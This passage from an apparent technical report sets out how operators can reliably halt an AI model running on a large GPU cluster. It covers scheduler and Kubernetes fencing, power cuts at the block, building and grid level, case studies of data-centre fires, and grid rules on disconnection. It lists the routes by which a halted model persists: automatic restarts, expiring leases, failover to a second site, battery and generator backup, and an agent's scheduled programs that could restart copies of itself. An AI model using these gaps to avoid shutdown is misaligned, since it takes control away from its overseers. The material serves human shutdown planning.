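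Before the trial, the team tagged each job with the slowdown its users could accept, from none to 50%. Conductor could then cap GPU power, pause jobs, or give a job fewer GPUs. To pause a training job, it sent a stop request that made the job save a checkpoint immediately. The cut on 1 May used only pauses and smaller GPU allocations, with no power caps. Across the trial, the team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs and met every power target without slowing any job more than its tag allowed.

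A second trial, in London in December 2025, tested how quickly a cluster could cut its power. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 96 newer GPUs drawing 130 kW. The UK network company National Grid and the US electricity research institute EPRI entered 22 requests through a web portal, some without warning. The cluster cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds in one case and by 40% in about a minute in another. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) reports that the cluster also held cuts of 10% to 40% for between two and ten hours, while the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance.

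People outside the company used the portal to set the size and timing of each cut without access to the jobs, and software inside the company selected which jobs to slow. A halt order from a developer's duty manager could work in much the same way, but it would list the model's jobs instead of giving a percentage.

These tests took place under favourable conditions, however. Emerald AI, which sells the software, employs most of both papers' authors. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* notes that the London cluster had been taken out of production for what it calls a small-scale demonstration. The cluster's 130 kW is about a thousandth of the example site's server load. Neither test tried to cut a cluster's power use to zero, and in Phoenix the team left real-time inference alone because its users accept no slowdown. Shutting down a model that is serving customers would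 mean stopping those inference jobs.

Larger trials have begun, but few details have been published. Emerald AI calls a 2026 test in Hillsboro, Oregon, its largest with NVIDIA, but doesn't give the number of GPUs or megawatts. It reports power reductions of 20% and of more than 25%, and one response that lasted 24 hours. The City of Santa Clara has announced a pilot of several megawatts in California. EPRI planned a test of nearly 100 MW, close to the size of the example site, in Virginia for late 2026.

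An orderly ramp-down also protects the electrical equipment and the grid from a sudden loss of the whole load. But Phoenix took 15 minutes to ramp down, and an intruder with a 10-gigabit connection could copy a terabyte of weights in less time. A ramp-down suits a planned pause, but if weights may be leaving the data centre, the operator should block the outside network first and then ramp down.

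### What a training run loses when it stops

*Checkpoint-Aware Coordination of LLM Training Loads for Power Grid Flexibility* (Cheng and Nguyen, 2026), a modelling study, shows how to calculate the work lost when a job is stopped. At any moment, a job has done an amount of work *x* and saved an amount *q*, which is never more than *x*. A graceful stop saves first, so *q* equals *x* and nothing is lost. An abrupt stop loses *x* − *q*, which the job has to repeat when it resumes.

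An abrupt stop therefore loses at most the work done since the last save. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster checkpointing, reports that runs on about 100,000 GPUs commonly save every 100 steps. At about 20 seconds a step, that is about every 33 minutes, so a stop at a random moment would lose about 17 minutes of work on average. If the developer's 15,120 GPUs were all training one model, that would be 4,200 GPU-hours, or 0.04% of a month's computing. With two hours between saves, an interval Cheng and Nguyen test in their model, the average loss would be 15,120 GPU-hours, still only 0.14% of the month. Restarting takes about another 10 minutes at the largest scale, according to *PHOENIX*.

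Lost work is a weak reason to hesitate before pausing a training run. A developer worried about it can save progress more often, though each save takes time and storage bandwidth.

Cheng and Nguyen also distinguish holding a job from releasing it. A held job stops computing but keeps its GPUs and everything in their memory, so it can resume without reloading. A released job gives up its GPUs and has to load a checkpoint to continue. Holding preserves more for someone investigating odd behaviour, but a single command can restart a held job, so it should be released if the question isn't settled quickly.

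Developers have often had to stop and resume training, mostly because of unplanned interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, yet Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand. In the team it studied, much less progress was lost on a later model after the team began saving more often and added a way to end jobs gracefully.

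Recovery has since improved a good deal. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a ByteDance system that kept 9,600 GPUs training productively for 97% of three months, despite more than 38,000 detected failures. Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) assumes a failure every 18 minutes. If each one stops the whole run for 10 minutes, only 44% of the time is productive. The paper's method raises this to 80% by training several complete copies of the model side by side, so the others can continue when one fails.

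### Why a halted workload starts again

The same recovery systems make a halt hard to sustain, because an operator who switches off a few servers only causes one more automatic restart on top of those that failures already cause each day. Lablup counted 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 GPUs, or one per 1,600 GPU-days or so. Meta's figures imply one per 2,100 GPU-days, and a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs is equivalent to one per 1,250. At those rates, a training run on the developer's 15,120 GPUs would break down between seven and 12 times a day.

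Lablup's cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares. Its software automatically retried jobs on the same servers after application errors and moved them to spare servers after serious hardware faults. In the 12 chains of retries that Lablup analysed, the software made 73 attempts and only four chains ended in a successful restart, though this was still a better rate than manual recovery achieved. The median interval between retries was 11 minutes, so someone who stopped such a job and watched it for 10 minutes could easily miss a restart.

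With the method for 100,000 GPUs, losing one copy hardly pauses the run. When the researchers deliberately killed a copy, the system took about three minutes to detect and handle the failure, and then the remaining copies could continue. In the paper's example with 12 copies, cutting power to one would leave the run at eleven-twelfths of its speed.

Serving software behaves similarly. An operator tells Kubernetes how many copies of a program to run, and Kubernetes maintains that number by replacing any copy that someone deletes. To stop the model, the operator has to set the number to zero, but a separate tool that enforces the approved configuration may set it back. If a machine loses contact with the control plane, Kubernetes by default waits about five minutes and then starts replacement copies on other machines. The original copies may still be running on the isolated machine, so isolating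 it can briefly increase the number of copies.

Many servers have a BMC setting that controls whether they stay off, switch on or go back to their previous state when electricity returns after a power cut. Servers set to switch on will boot as soon as someone closes the breakers, and the scheduler may then give them their old jobs.

### Fencing the workload, step by step

Database engineers met this problem long ago. If a database's main server stops responding, a standby can take over, but the main server may only have lost its connection. Both would then accept changes, and their records would diverge. Engineers prevent this by fencing, which means making sure the old server can no longer act before anyone relies on it being stopped. For an AI workload that nothing is meant to replace, the steps are as follows.

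1. **Turn off the automation.** The cloud company disables retries, automatic scaling and failover for the model, and sets the number of copies to zero in the approved configuration as well as in the live system. In Slurm, it cancels the jobs waiting in the queue along with the running ones and bars the developer's account from submitting more.

2. **Revoke leases and credentials.** The monitoring system stops renewing the servers' short-lived permissions to run. The cloud company and the developer revoke the accounts that the jobs use to reach storage, other services and the scheduler. Many login systems issue passes that stay valid until they expire, often for an hour, because servers check them without contacting the issuer. The operator has to wait that long or replace the key that signs the passes, which logs everyone else out as well.

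3. **Block storage and the network.** Refusing reads prevents a restarted job from loading the weights, and refusing writes prevents a job that is still running from altering checkpoints or records. Some storage systems can do this with a counter. Each permission to run carries a number, and storage rejects requests with a lower number than the latest one it has been given. Raising that number above any that a job holds shuts all of them out at once. On the network, the cloud company blocks the model's outside connections but keeps the management connection open.

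4. **Remove power.** The cloud company switches the servers off through their BMCs and sets them to stay off when electricity returns. The landlord opens the breakers for any that don't respond.

5. **Confirm from outside.** The landlord reads the power meters on the 60 feeds. Someone outside the site sends a test request to the model's address, and someone else checks the storage system's own record for attempts to read the weights. With retries 11 minutes apart, the watch should last at least half an hour.

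If operators cut power before turning off the automation, the scheduler may move the job to other blocks. If model weights may be leaving the data centre, operators should cut the outside connections first, even before turning off the automation. Anyone who wants a copy of the servers' memory has to take it before the servers lose power.

A lease, or expiring permission, works as a safeguard only if its expiry stops the server. In October 2025, Amazon's servers kept running after their leases expired. An intruder with full control of a server could also delete the lease check. Leases protect well against broken connections, but against a capable intruder the operator needs to cut the power and have an outsider confirm that it is off.

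### A model served from two sites

Suppose the developer serves its model from 30 blocks at the example site and another 30 at a second site. Each block can answer 1,000 requests per second. Customers send 36,000 requests per second, and a load balancer splits them evenly between the two sites, so each site runs at 60% of capacity.

The developer cancels only the serving jobs at the first site. Within seconds, the load balancer detects that the first site is not responding and sends all traffic to the second, which can handle only 30,000 requests per second. Automatic scaling then tries to add six more blocks. If those are free, the model soon runs on 36 blocks and answers all 36,000 requests per second. The halt has freed 15,120 GPUs at the first site, but after a few slow minutes, users have the same service as before.

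Traffic can shift even without an outage. Williams and colleagues linked two clusters of 80 GPUs, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, behind a load balancer that routed requests according to response time. When they capped the power in Ashburn, its answers slowed, and the load balancer sent part of the traffic to Chicago. Power use in Chicago rose by 3.1 kW, and automatic scaling there brought in more GPUs. The average wait for the start of an answer in Ashburn grew by only about 30 milliseconds. The trial was designed to achieve this, and the result was good for the grid, but it also means that someone who caps power at one site to limit a model can bring more GPUs into use at another.

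Now suppose the developer fences the model properly, but the management link to the second site is down. Each permission to run lasts 10 minutes, and the system that renews it is outside both sites.

| Time | Step | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Turn off failover and scaling; set copies to zero | Copies shut down | Command doesn't arrive |
| 09:01 | Withdraw the shared endpoint | No new requests | No new requests, but tasks in progress continue |
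| 09:02 | Stop renewing permissions | Blocked from restarting | Last permissions have up to 10 minutes left |
| 09:05 | Switch off through BMCs | Power falls to almost nothing | Command doesn't arrive |
| 09:12 | Last permissions expire | Off | Servers shut themselves down |
| 09:13 | Ask both landlords for meter readings | Off | Off, if the readings agree |

The extra minute at the end allows for differences between the clocks. Until 09:13, the developer has to assume that the model is still running at the second site. If the meters at that site still show a full load, someone there has to cut the power, so the developer needs the site's phone number and an agreement with its landlord.

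When training spans two sites, a second copy of the run could also start from the last checkpoint while the first is still going. Both copies may then save to the same place and corrupt each other's checkpoints. The numbered permissions in step 3 prevent this, because storage accepts saves only from the newer copy.

### Weights, keys and evidence after the stop

Stopping a model leaves its files in place, and each copy of the weights is worth stealing. If the developer keeps a complete copy on the drives in each rack for quick loading, its 30 blocks hold 210 copies, in addition to the checkpoints and backups in central storage.

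Encrypting the drives helps protect the weights once the servers are off, provided the keys are stored elsewhere. A running server needs the key in its memory, so encryption offers little protection from an intruder who already controls that server. The developer should keep the keys in a separate service outside the cluster and disable them as part of the halt, so that a server someone switches back on can't read the weights. Servers that loaded the weights earlier can keep using them until they lose power, so disabling the keys doesn't replace step 4.

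Disabling a key is reversible, but deleting it makes every file encrypted with it permanently unreadable. O'Brien and colleagues include destroying the model among the possible forms of shutdown, and deleting the keys would be the quickest way to do it. But this would also destroy the main evidence of what went wrong, and a court may have ordered the developer to preserve the files. It would be a mistake to let one person delete the keys in the first hour.

 

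The contents of GPU and server memory fade within seconds to minutes once the power is off, which protects the weights but erases evidence such as an intruder's tools or an agent's unfinished work. One compromise is to isolate the network, keep a few affected servers running so investigators can copy their memory, and switch off the rest. A server still powered by a rack battery keeps the weights in memory.

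The off-site logs should already be safe. Other records are easy to lose in the days after a halt: the scheduler's database, the BMCs' event logs, the key service's list of who asked for which key, and the load balancer's settings. Many systems delete such records automatically after a few weeks, so the developer and the cloud company need to suspend deletion on the first day. They should compute a digital fingerprint of each saved file and give it to someone outside both companies, so anyone can later check that the file hasn't changed.

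Technicians normally replace failed drives and servers without asking anyone, and the old parts leave the building. During a halt, the cloud company should stop all such work on the 30 blocks, lock the racks and log every visit. Preferably, one person from the cloud company and one from the landlord should be present at each visit. The cloud company will want its hardware back soon, because at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, 15,120 idle GPUs cost about $1.1 million a day in lost rent. The parties can shorten the wait by agreeing that the cloud company may erase the servers and rent them to someone else once investigators have copied the drives they need.

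### Who may restart the workload

That cost, and the customers' complaints, will put pressure on whoever can restore the model. The developer should name that person and a deputy in advance, and choose someone who isn't responsible for the service's revenue. O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding who has authority before any incident. Their framework covers restoring service as well as stopping it, and they expect outside parties to be involved after a severe incident.

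At the example site, the developer's named person should have to decide that the model may run, and the cloud company's duty manager should have to lift the blocks, so that neither company can restart the model alone. If the halt followed an official order, whoever issued the order has to agree as well.

The conditions for restarting a workload depend on why it stopped, but a few nearly always apply. The developer must be able to explain the cause, or at least have limited what the model can do if the cause recurs. Monitoring must work at every layer. The companies must have replaced any credentials that the jobs or an intruder could have used, and investigators must have the copies they need.

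A halt shouldn't end automatically. Operators often use a Slurm reservation to keep jobs off machines during maintenance, but a reservation normally has an end time, and waiting jobs can start when it passes. That is convenient after a routine repair, such as replacing a fan, but dangerous if the waiting jobs would run a model that is still under investigation.

The restart should happen in stages. Cheng and Nguyen point out that many jobs reloading at once compete for storage and can overload a power line. Starting with one block also lets the developer watch the model at small scale and stop it again with two breakers.

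### Customers who depend on the model

By the time a developer withdraws a model, a hospital may be using it to sort messages from patients, or a software company may have built its product around it. Fear of harming these customers could delay a justified halt. O'Brien and colleagues recommend telling customers in their contracts that the developer may restrict or withdraw the model, and agreeing fallbacks with them beforehand.

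A fallback can be an older model, another company's model or people doing the work by hand. An older model is the easiest to arrange, but it may share the fault that caused the halt, and it will also go down if it runs on the same blocks. The developer should keep the older model at another site with separate credentials. Capacity is usually the limit. If the fallback can answer only 7,200 of the 36,000 requests per second, a fifth of the demand, the developer has to decide in advance whose requests it will answer.

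O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that limits requests per hour for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. That is reasonable when the problem is misuse by other customers. But if the model itself is behaving dangerously, or an intruder has taken over an approved customer's account, the exemption lets the problem continue. In either case, approved customers should also move to the fallback, but sooner than everyone else and with a phone call.

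Many customer programs automatically retry failed requests, and thousands of them doing so can overload the fallback. A clear error message with an instruction to stop retrying or use another address prevents much of this. Customers can rehearse the switch to the fallback by turning off the model for an hour on a quiet day.

### Copies and effects elsewhere

Even if a shutdown at the example site works perfectly, it stops only the copies running there. The same model may be running at the developer's other sites, with a partner that holds the weights, or on a thief's computers. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that a developer offers through an interface it controls, and they regard such restrictions as largely unenforceable once the weights are public. They also advise developers to be careful about partners who have access to weights. A developer that records everywhere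 it has sent the weights can at least contact those places quickly.

Switching off 15,120 GPUs does not undo the model's earlier actions. An agent may have sent emails, changed a customer's code, opened accounts with other companies or scheduled programs to run next week. The developer needs the agent's logs to find out what it did, and has to ask each outside company to revoke the agent's access and reverse its changes where possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that blocking one necessary step towards a catastrophe makes that route less likely, but other routes need checking separately. For an agent, that check should begin with the accounts and scheduled programs that could start another copy of it elsewhere.

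## Cutting the power at the building or the grid

A server can't compute without electricity, whoever controls its software. Cutting the power is therefore the last resort when the scheduler and the BMCs don't respond, or when an intruder may be faking their responses. Because the site's sources of electricity back each other up, operators have to disconnect all of them or cut the power downstream of the point where they join. At the example site, that point is the pair of breakers on each block.

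### What each cut does

| Cut at the example site | Effect on the servers | What stays live |
|---|---|---|
| Open both breakers on a block | That block stops at once | Everything above the breakers, and the cooling |
| Press an EPO | Its room or zone stops at once, often with the cooling | Supplies above the open breakers, and the batteries' own terminals |
| Isolate the UPS on both feeds | The blocks it supplies stop at once | Grid, generators and the batteries' own terminals |
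| Block the generators | None while the grid supply is on | Grid and UPS |
| Stop the cooling | They slow down, then switch themselves off | All the power |
| Open the utility breaker | None if the generators start | Generators and UPS |

Opening a block's breakers is the most selective of these. It leaves the cooling on, so hot parts cool down normally. If the racks contain their own batteries, someone also has to switch those off, rack by rack.

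An emergency power off (EPO) button cuts power to a whole room. Pressing it usually sends current to a coil in each breaker, which releases the spring that opens the breaker. The coil needs its own small power supply, and the button does nothing if that supply has failed. Some designers instead use a coil that holds the breaker closed only while the coil has power. This makes shutdown more reliable but is worse for uptime, because a fault in the control wiring then turns off the room.

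Suppose the example site has ten halls of ten blocks, with one EPO button in each hall. Shutting down the site would mean pressing ten buttons instead of opening 200 breakers. If the developer's 30 blocks filled three halls, pressing three buttons would stop the model. If they were spread evenly over six halls, it would take six buttons, which would also stop 30 blocks of other customers' work.

If a technician turns off only the inverter in a UPS, the unit will often switch the servers to its electronic bypass by design, which keeps them running on unconditioned grid power. To isolate the UPS, the technician has to open its output breaker and check that the manual bypass is open too. Pressing stop on a generator may leave its controller in automatic mode, ready to start the engine again, so staff have to turn the controller off and lock it.

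Stopping the cooling takes longer to work, and the delay depends on how much water the pipes hold. If a block's water circuit holds 5,000 litres and the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, 1 MW of heat warms the water by almost 3°C a minute, or 20°C in about seven minutes. If the pumps stop as well, the chips overheat much sooner and shut themselves down. Stopping the cooling wears the hardware and gives the operator little control over which servers stop first, so opening a breaker is better if anyone can reach one.

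### The order that leaves the load dead

To stop the model and nothing more, the landlord opens the 60 breakers on the developer's blocks and locks them. To make a whole building dead, the order matters more:

1. Warn everyone in the building and, for a large load, the grid operator.
2. Turn off the generators' automatic start and lock their controls.
3. Open both breakers on every block, or press the EPOs.
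4. Switch off any batteries in the racks.
5. Open the UPS outputs, the bypasses and the battery breakers.
6. Turn off the cooling, then open the utility breakers.
7. Padlock every open breaker, tag it with the name of the person who locked it, and test that the conductors are dead.

If staff open the utility breaker before step 2, the generators start within seconds and staff have to deal with running engines. Keeping the cooling on until step 6 protects the hardware, but in a fire the crew may want the fans off early because fans spread smoke. When speed matters more than leaving the building safe, the landlord can do step 3 first and the rest afterwards.

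The padlocks protect electricians and also stop a night technician from restoring the power by reflex. The technician can phone the person named on the tag.

### Dangers to people and equipment

At 480 volts, a block drawing 1 MW takes about 1,200 amperes. If a breaker fails as it opens, or a tool slips, the current can jump through the air in an arc flash, a blast of hot gas and molten metal that can kill anyone in front of the cabinet. Breakers of the right rating can interrupt a full load safely, but plain isolating switches often can't, and opening one under load may cause an arc flash. Staff can operate motorised breakers from another room.

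Batteries are harder to make safe because their terminals stay live even when an open breaker disconnects them from the servers. They also supply direct current, which makes arcs harder to extinguish because it doesn't fall to zero as alternating current does, 120 times a second on a 60-hertz supply. Capacitors inside the UPS can hold a dangerous charge for several minutes after everything appears to be off.

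Electricity can also flow into a power line from the customer's side. During the Virginia fault of July 2026, one data centre fed current back into the damaged line, according to preliminary findings that the local utility, Dominion, presented alongside Wharton's slides. Such a line can kill workers even when the utility's breaker is open, so they test and earth the conductors before touching them.

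Most servers survive an abrupt power cut, but it can corrupt files that a program was writing, and in a group of thousands of machines some old drives and power supplies won't start again. Recovery can take a lot of work, as Cloudflare's long rebuild after its 2023 outage shows. The damage and recovery work are modest compared with a model doing serious harm, but they are a good reason to try the BMCs first.

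### What the rules on emergency disconnection require

The US National Electrical Code sets wiring rules for buildings and becomes law where states and cities adopt it. Article 645, which covers rooms for computing equipment, requires a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room or in a designated zone. It also requires a way to disconnect the room's dedicated cooling and close its fire and smoke dampers. Authorised staff and emergency responders must be able to reach the controls easily in a fire. If the room contains a UPS, the control must also disconnect the battery from its load.

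However, Article 645 is optional. Designers can use its looser wiring rules, such as those for cables under a raised floor, if they meet conditions that include installing an emergency disconnect. Designers who follow the ordinary wiring rules don't need the disconnect under this article. The article also exempts "critical operations data systems", which include systems that must run continuously for business continuity. Their owners can omit the remote control if they have an approved procedure for removing power, qualified staff always available to guide responders, smoke detection, fire suppression and suitable cabling under the floor.

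Many AI data centres could qualify under one of these two routes, so an assessor can't assume that a US site has an EPO. But a site that relies on the exemption should have a written procedure for turning everything off and someone on every shift who knows it, which an EPO alone doesn't guarantee.

PE-10 is the equivalent control in NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal computer systems. Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff* gives an older version, which requires the ability to shut off power to any component that "may be malfunctioning or threatened" without anyone having to approach it. The control applied to moderate- and high-impact systems, and for high-impact systems the shutoff also had to be protected against accidental or unauthorised use. The current revision includes that protection in the basic control and leaves the organisation to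 specify the equipment and the location of the switches.

PE-10 doesn't bind a commercial AI site with no federal work. It was also written for faulty or endangered equipment, and a model that misbehaves on working servers doesn't fit that description well. Owners can still follow its approach. A hinged cover and an alarm prevent most accidental presses of the shutoff button without slowing down a firefighter, but a locked cabinet would cause a delay unless the fire crew can get to the key.

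### How long the example site runs after a utility cut

When the utility breaker opens, the batteries take over without a gap. If the generators are carrying the full load a minute later, the batteries will have used about a fifth of their charge, and the model's users will not have noticed the outage.

A large diesel generator burns about 0.27 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour. The servers draw 100 MW, and cooling and other equipment raise the load to 130 MW, so the site would burn about 35,000 litres an hour on generators. A 48-hour supply is therefore nearly 1.7 million litres. Running the site for longer would require a 30,000-litre tanker every 51 minutes. If police turned the tankers away, the stored fuel would keep the computing going until the third day.

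Those 48 hours assume a full load. If only the developer's 30 blocks keep running, with their share of the cooling, consumption falls to about 10,500 litres an hour and the same fuel lasts 160 hours. One block could run for 200 days by the same calculation. The fuel would run out much sooner at a real site, because engines are inefficient at light load and the fuel may be in separate tanks. Still, an intruder who controls the scheduler could make the fuel last longer by stopping other customers' jobs.

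The batteries behave the same way. Batteries rated to supply 100 MW for five minutes hold 8.3 megawatt-hours. If the cloud company has already slowed the GPUs so that the servers draw 40 MW, the batteries will last at least 12 minutes. An operator who combines a software ramp-down with a grid cut should expect the servers to run past the rated five minutes.

| Site | How long the GPUs run after a utility cut |
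|---|---|
| Example site | 48 hours at full load |
| Example site with only the developer's 30 blocks running | Up to about 160 hours |
| Same site without generators | 5 minutes at full load |
| GPUs with no generator, UPS or other storage | A fraction of a second |

The last two rows describe sites where a utility can stop the computing by itself. To keep it stopped after power returns, someone still has to open the block breakers or set the servers to stay off.

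### Strasbourg, March 2021

The best public record of people trying to cut all power to a data centre comes from a fire. OVH, a French cloud company, operated four buildings in Strasbourg, SBG1 to SBG4. Just after half past midnight on 10 March 2021, fire broke out almost simultaneously in a UPS and its batteries, which were in separate rooms on the ground floor of SBG2. The French industrial accident bureau, BEA-RI, reconstructed the night in its *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022).

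| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | Fire alarm in SBG2 |
| 00:37 | A guard reaches the power room and finds thick black smoke |
| 00:39 | Staff evacuate the building |
| 00:42 | OVH calls the fire service |
| 00:52 | The fire service alerts the local electricity network company |
| 00:58 | Order to cut the site's power |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrive and see electric arcs |
| 01:13 | OVH cuts the backup supplies of SBG2 |
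| 01:27 | The network company's team arrives |
| 01:28 | OVH cuts the backup supplies of the other three buildings |
| 01:42 | Fire has spread to the whole first floor |
| 01:50 | The network company cuts the grid supply from an upstream substation |
| 02:00 | Fire engulfs all of SBG2 |
| 02:14 | Firefighters still find current in SBG2 |
| About 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by the bureau's estimate, and large-scale use of water begins |
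| 02:57 | A fireboat arrives |
| 03:28 | No current remains on the site |
| 10:02 | The fire is out |

OVH had no easily accessible switch to cut power to the whole site. The fire service first asked whether the network company could work at the smaller substation that fed SBG2, but the network company said no because OVH owned that substation. By the time the network company's team arrived, the fire had made the substations on the site too dangerous to use, so the team cut the power remotely at the next substation up the line. This was 58 minutes after the fire service had alerted the network company.

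The generators would have started automatically during the fire, so OVH's staff had to disable them before grid power was cut, and they did. Nobody knew how long the batteries would last, though the network company estimated about 20 minutes. That estimate fits the current that firefighters found at 02:14, 24 minutes after the cut.

The fire service's report appears to give a different time. Donelan (2022), in *OVH data center fire (2021) report*, summarised it from press coverage for a mailing list of network engineers. According to that summary, the network company arrived at 01:20, had trouble cutting the electricity, and effectively disconnected the site at 03:28, when there was still current in the inverters.

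Both accounts record a change at 03:28. Most likely, the grid breaker opened at 01:50, the batteries ran down over the next half hour or so, and the fire crews could treat the whole site as without power only at 03:28. The remark about the inverters doesn't quite fit this explanation, because BEA-RI records no current anywhere from 03:28. It would make more sense as a description of the site soon after 01:50. The bureau's figure of 02:30 is an estimate, based partly on when the crews began using large amounts of water.

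All three times are useful for a shutdown plan. From the order at 00:58, it took 52 minutes to cut the grid supply, about 92 minutes to make the site safe and 150 minutes until no current remained. The servers still had power when the grid supply was cut at 01:50, so a report at that point that the power was off would have been misleading.

BEA-RI concluded that a data centre should be able to isolate itself from the grid without waiting for an outside company, and that OVH should rehearse the procedure with the fire service. It also observed that redundant supplies, though essential in normal operation, can hinder the emergency services if nobody has prepared a simple way to disable them.

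### Pangyo, Daejeon and the Gulf

At 15:19 on 15 October 2022, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in the basement of SK C&C's data centre at Pangyo, near Seoul. SK C&C was the landlord for Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app and had about 32,000 servers in the building. Part of the power supply failed within minutes. At 16:52, after firefighters warned that the water they needed to use created an electrical danger, SK C&C cut power to the entire building. It must have shut off the generators too, since they would have started if only the grid supply had been cut.

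Kakao took 127.5 hours to restore all its services. Some of the tools it needed to switch to other sites ran only in Pangyo. If the landlord and the fire service together decide to cut the power, a tenant in that position loses its servers and its means of managing the outage at the same time.

Staff shut down most of the systems that went offline in the 2025 fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computers for the government. On the evening of 26 September, a battery caught fire while workers were moving lithium-ion UPS batteries out of a server room. By the government's first count, the fire hit 96 systems directly. It also disabled the cooling, so staff shut down another 551 systems to keep them from overheating.

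The fire, not the shutdown, destroyed G-Drive, a storage service that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files and had no backup elsewhere. A model's logs would also have been lost if the only copy had been in that building. Police later found that the workers had turned off the batteries' main power but not an auxiliary supply, the kind of mistake that step 7 above is meant to catch.

The clearest case of outsiders cutting both grid and backup power comes from the war in the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, AWS reported that objects had struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, and that the fire department had shut off power to the building and its generators. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. It later said that drones had hit two of its sites in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS said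 the strikes had themselves disrupted power, as well as causing structural damage and water damage from firefighting, so not every loss of power at the three sites was a deliberate cut.

These cases show that a fire department can get generators turned off within hours, but that it needs someone on site who knows where the controls are. Fire crews cut power to save lives and buildings, so staff at all these sites had good reason to cooperate. None of the cases shows how long a cut would take if the operator objected.

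### The grid as a switch

Utilities can disconnect large customers, and Texas now requires them to be equipped to disconnect new ones. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) covers firm load shed, in which utilities cut off paying customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Before a new customer connects at transmission voltage, its utility must have a protocol and any equipment needed to curtail the customer's load in such an emergency. The utility must also confer with the customer, as far as feasible, to coordinate the load shedding.

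Utility Dive reports that the mandatory rule applies to loads of 75 MW or more, while Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* says it covers every non-critical load that connects at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025. The law's text supports the second reading, because the 75 MW threshold appears in neighbouring provisions but not in this one. Under either reading, the rule would cover a site the size of the example site if it connected after that date.

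A second provision is more relevant to stopping a workload. Once the grid operator, ERCOT, has used nearly all its other options, it may have a utility tell large customers with enough backup generation to either run that generation or curtail their load, whichever they choose. Both options relieve the grid equally, but curtailing load shuts the model down, while switching to backup generation leaves it running.

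The law also creates a voluntary programme that pays large customers to reduce demand on at least 24 hours' notice. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the notice period was important because data centres contain sensitive equipment worth billions.

A year later, Texas regulators gave little weight to the argument about equipment. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes an order of 24 July 2026 about a 260 MW AI data centre that Crusoe proposed to develop with Google beside an existing wind farm in Armstrong County. In a transmission emergency, the data centre must disconnect fully from ERCOT's system within 30 minutes of being instructed to, and it is not paid for doing so. ERCOT is to give 60 minutes' warning when practicable.

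Crusoe argued that 30-minute shutdowns would damage servers and could cause data loss. The regulator answered that the grid's needs come first and that the companies had accepted the risk in exchange for a faster connection. The companies also objected to the size of the cut. A neighbouring data centre of 265 MW already had a similar obligation, so together the two would have to shed 525.5 MW, about twice the wind farm's capacity. The regulator replied that if only one of them disconnected, the other would use all the wind power, leaving none for the grid.

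A data centre disconnected from ERCOT can keep its GPUs running if it has another power supply, such as the 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction at the wider site. White & Case suggest that the 30-minute rule may encourage developers to build long-duration batteries and independent power systems. If it does, the rule will make some data centres harder to shut down from outside, even though it makes data centres easier to disconnect from the grid.

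Officials elsewhere have also prepared to cut grid power to data centres. According to S&P Global, PJM obtained a federal emergency order during a heatwave in July 2026 that let it direct transmission owners to curtail data centres with backup generation as a last resort. ReliabilityFirst (2026) reports that on the evening of 2 July, PJM warned large customers that they might have to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes, but it never took that step. Here too, the aim was to free electricity for homes, and the computing would have continued on the generators.

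### Why a sudden drop can endanger the grid

A grid has to match generation and demand from moment to moment. If a large load disappears, the turbines keep receiving the same steam, gas or water but have less to push against, so they speed up and the grid's frequency rises. The initial rate of rise is

*rate = f × P ÷ (2 × H × S)*

where *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the lost load, *S* is the capacity of the generators running, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply that capacity. Take an isolated grid with 20,000 MW of generators and an *H* of four seconds. Losing 1,000 MW at once raises the frequency by 0.375 hertz per second at first. Losing 100 MW raises it a tenth as fast, which gives the generators' speed controls much more time to respond. If the frequency climbs too far, protective equipment disconnects generators, and the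 grid may then have too little power instead of too much.

Voltage rises too. Heavily loaded lines tend to pull the voltage down, so operators compensate with capacitor banks. When the load disappears, the capacitors are still connected and push the voltage up until an operator or an automatic control switches them off.

Both effects appeared in Virginia on 22 July 2026. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in just over a minute, and the frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, against a normal 60. Capacitor banks tripped as the voltage rose. Operators connected two reactors to lower the voltage, the first about two and a half minutes after the first loss of load and the second after about three and a half. PJM reports that it brought generation and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

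The grid therefore absorbed a loss of almost 4,000 MW without significant harm. But PJM is part of the interconnected grid of eastern North America, and the load was spread over many sites. Texas has a separate, much smaller grid, where the same loss would change the frequency more. These events are also getting larger. Earlier ones in the same part of Virginia, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved about 1,500 MW each.

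NERC (2026) says in the background to its alert on data centres that planning studies had not predicted such losses. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) adds that rapid changes in these loads can affect voltage stability, frequency response and the coordination of protective equipment. A relay set for one pattern of power flow may operate incorrectly when that pattern changes within seconds.

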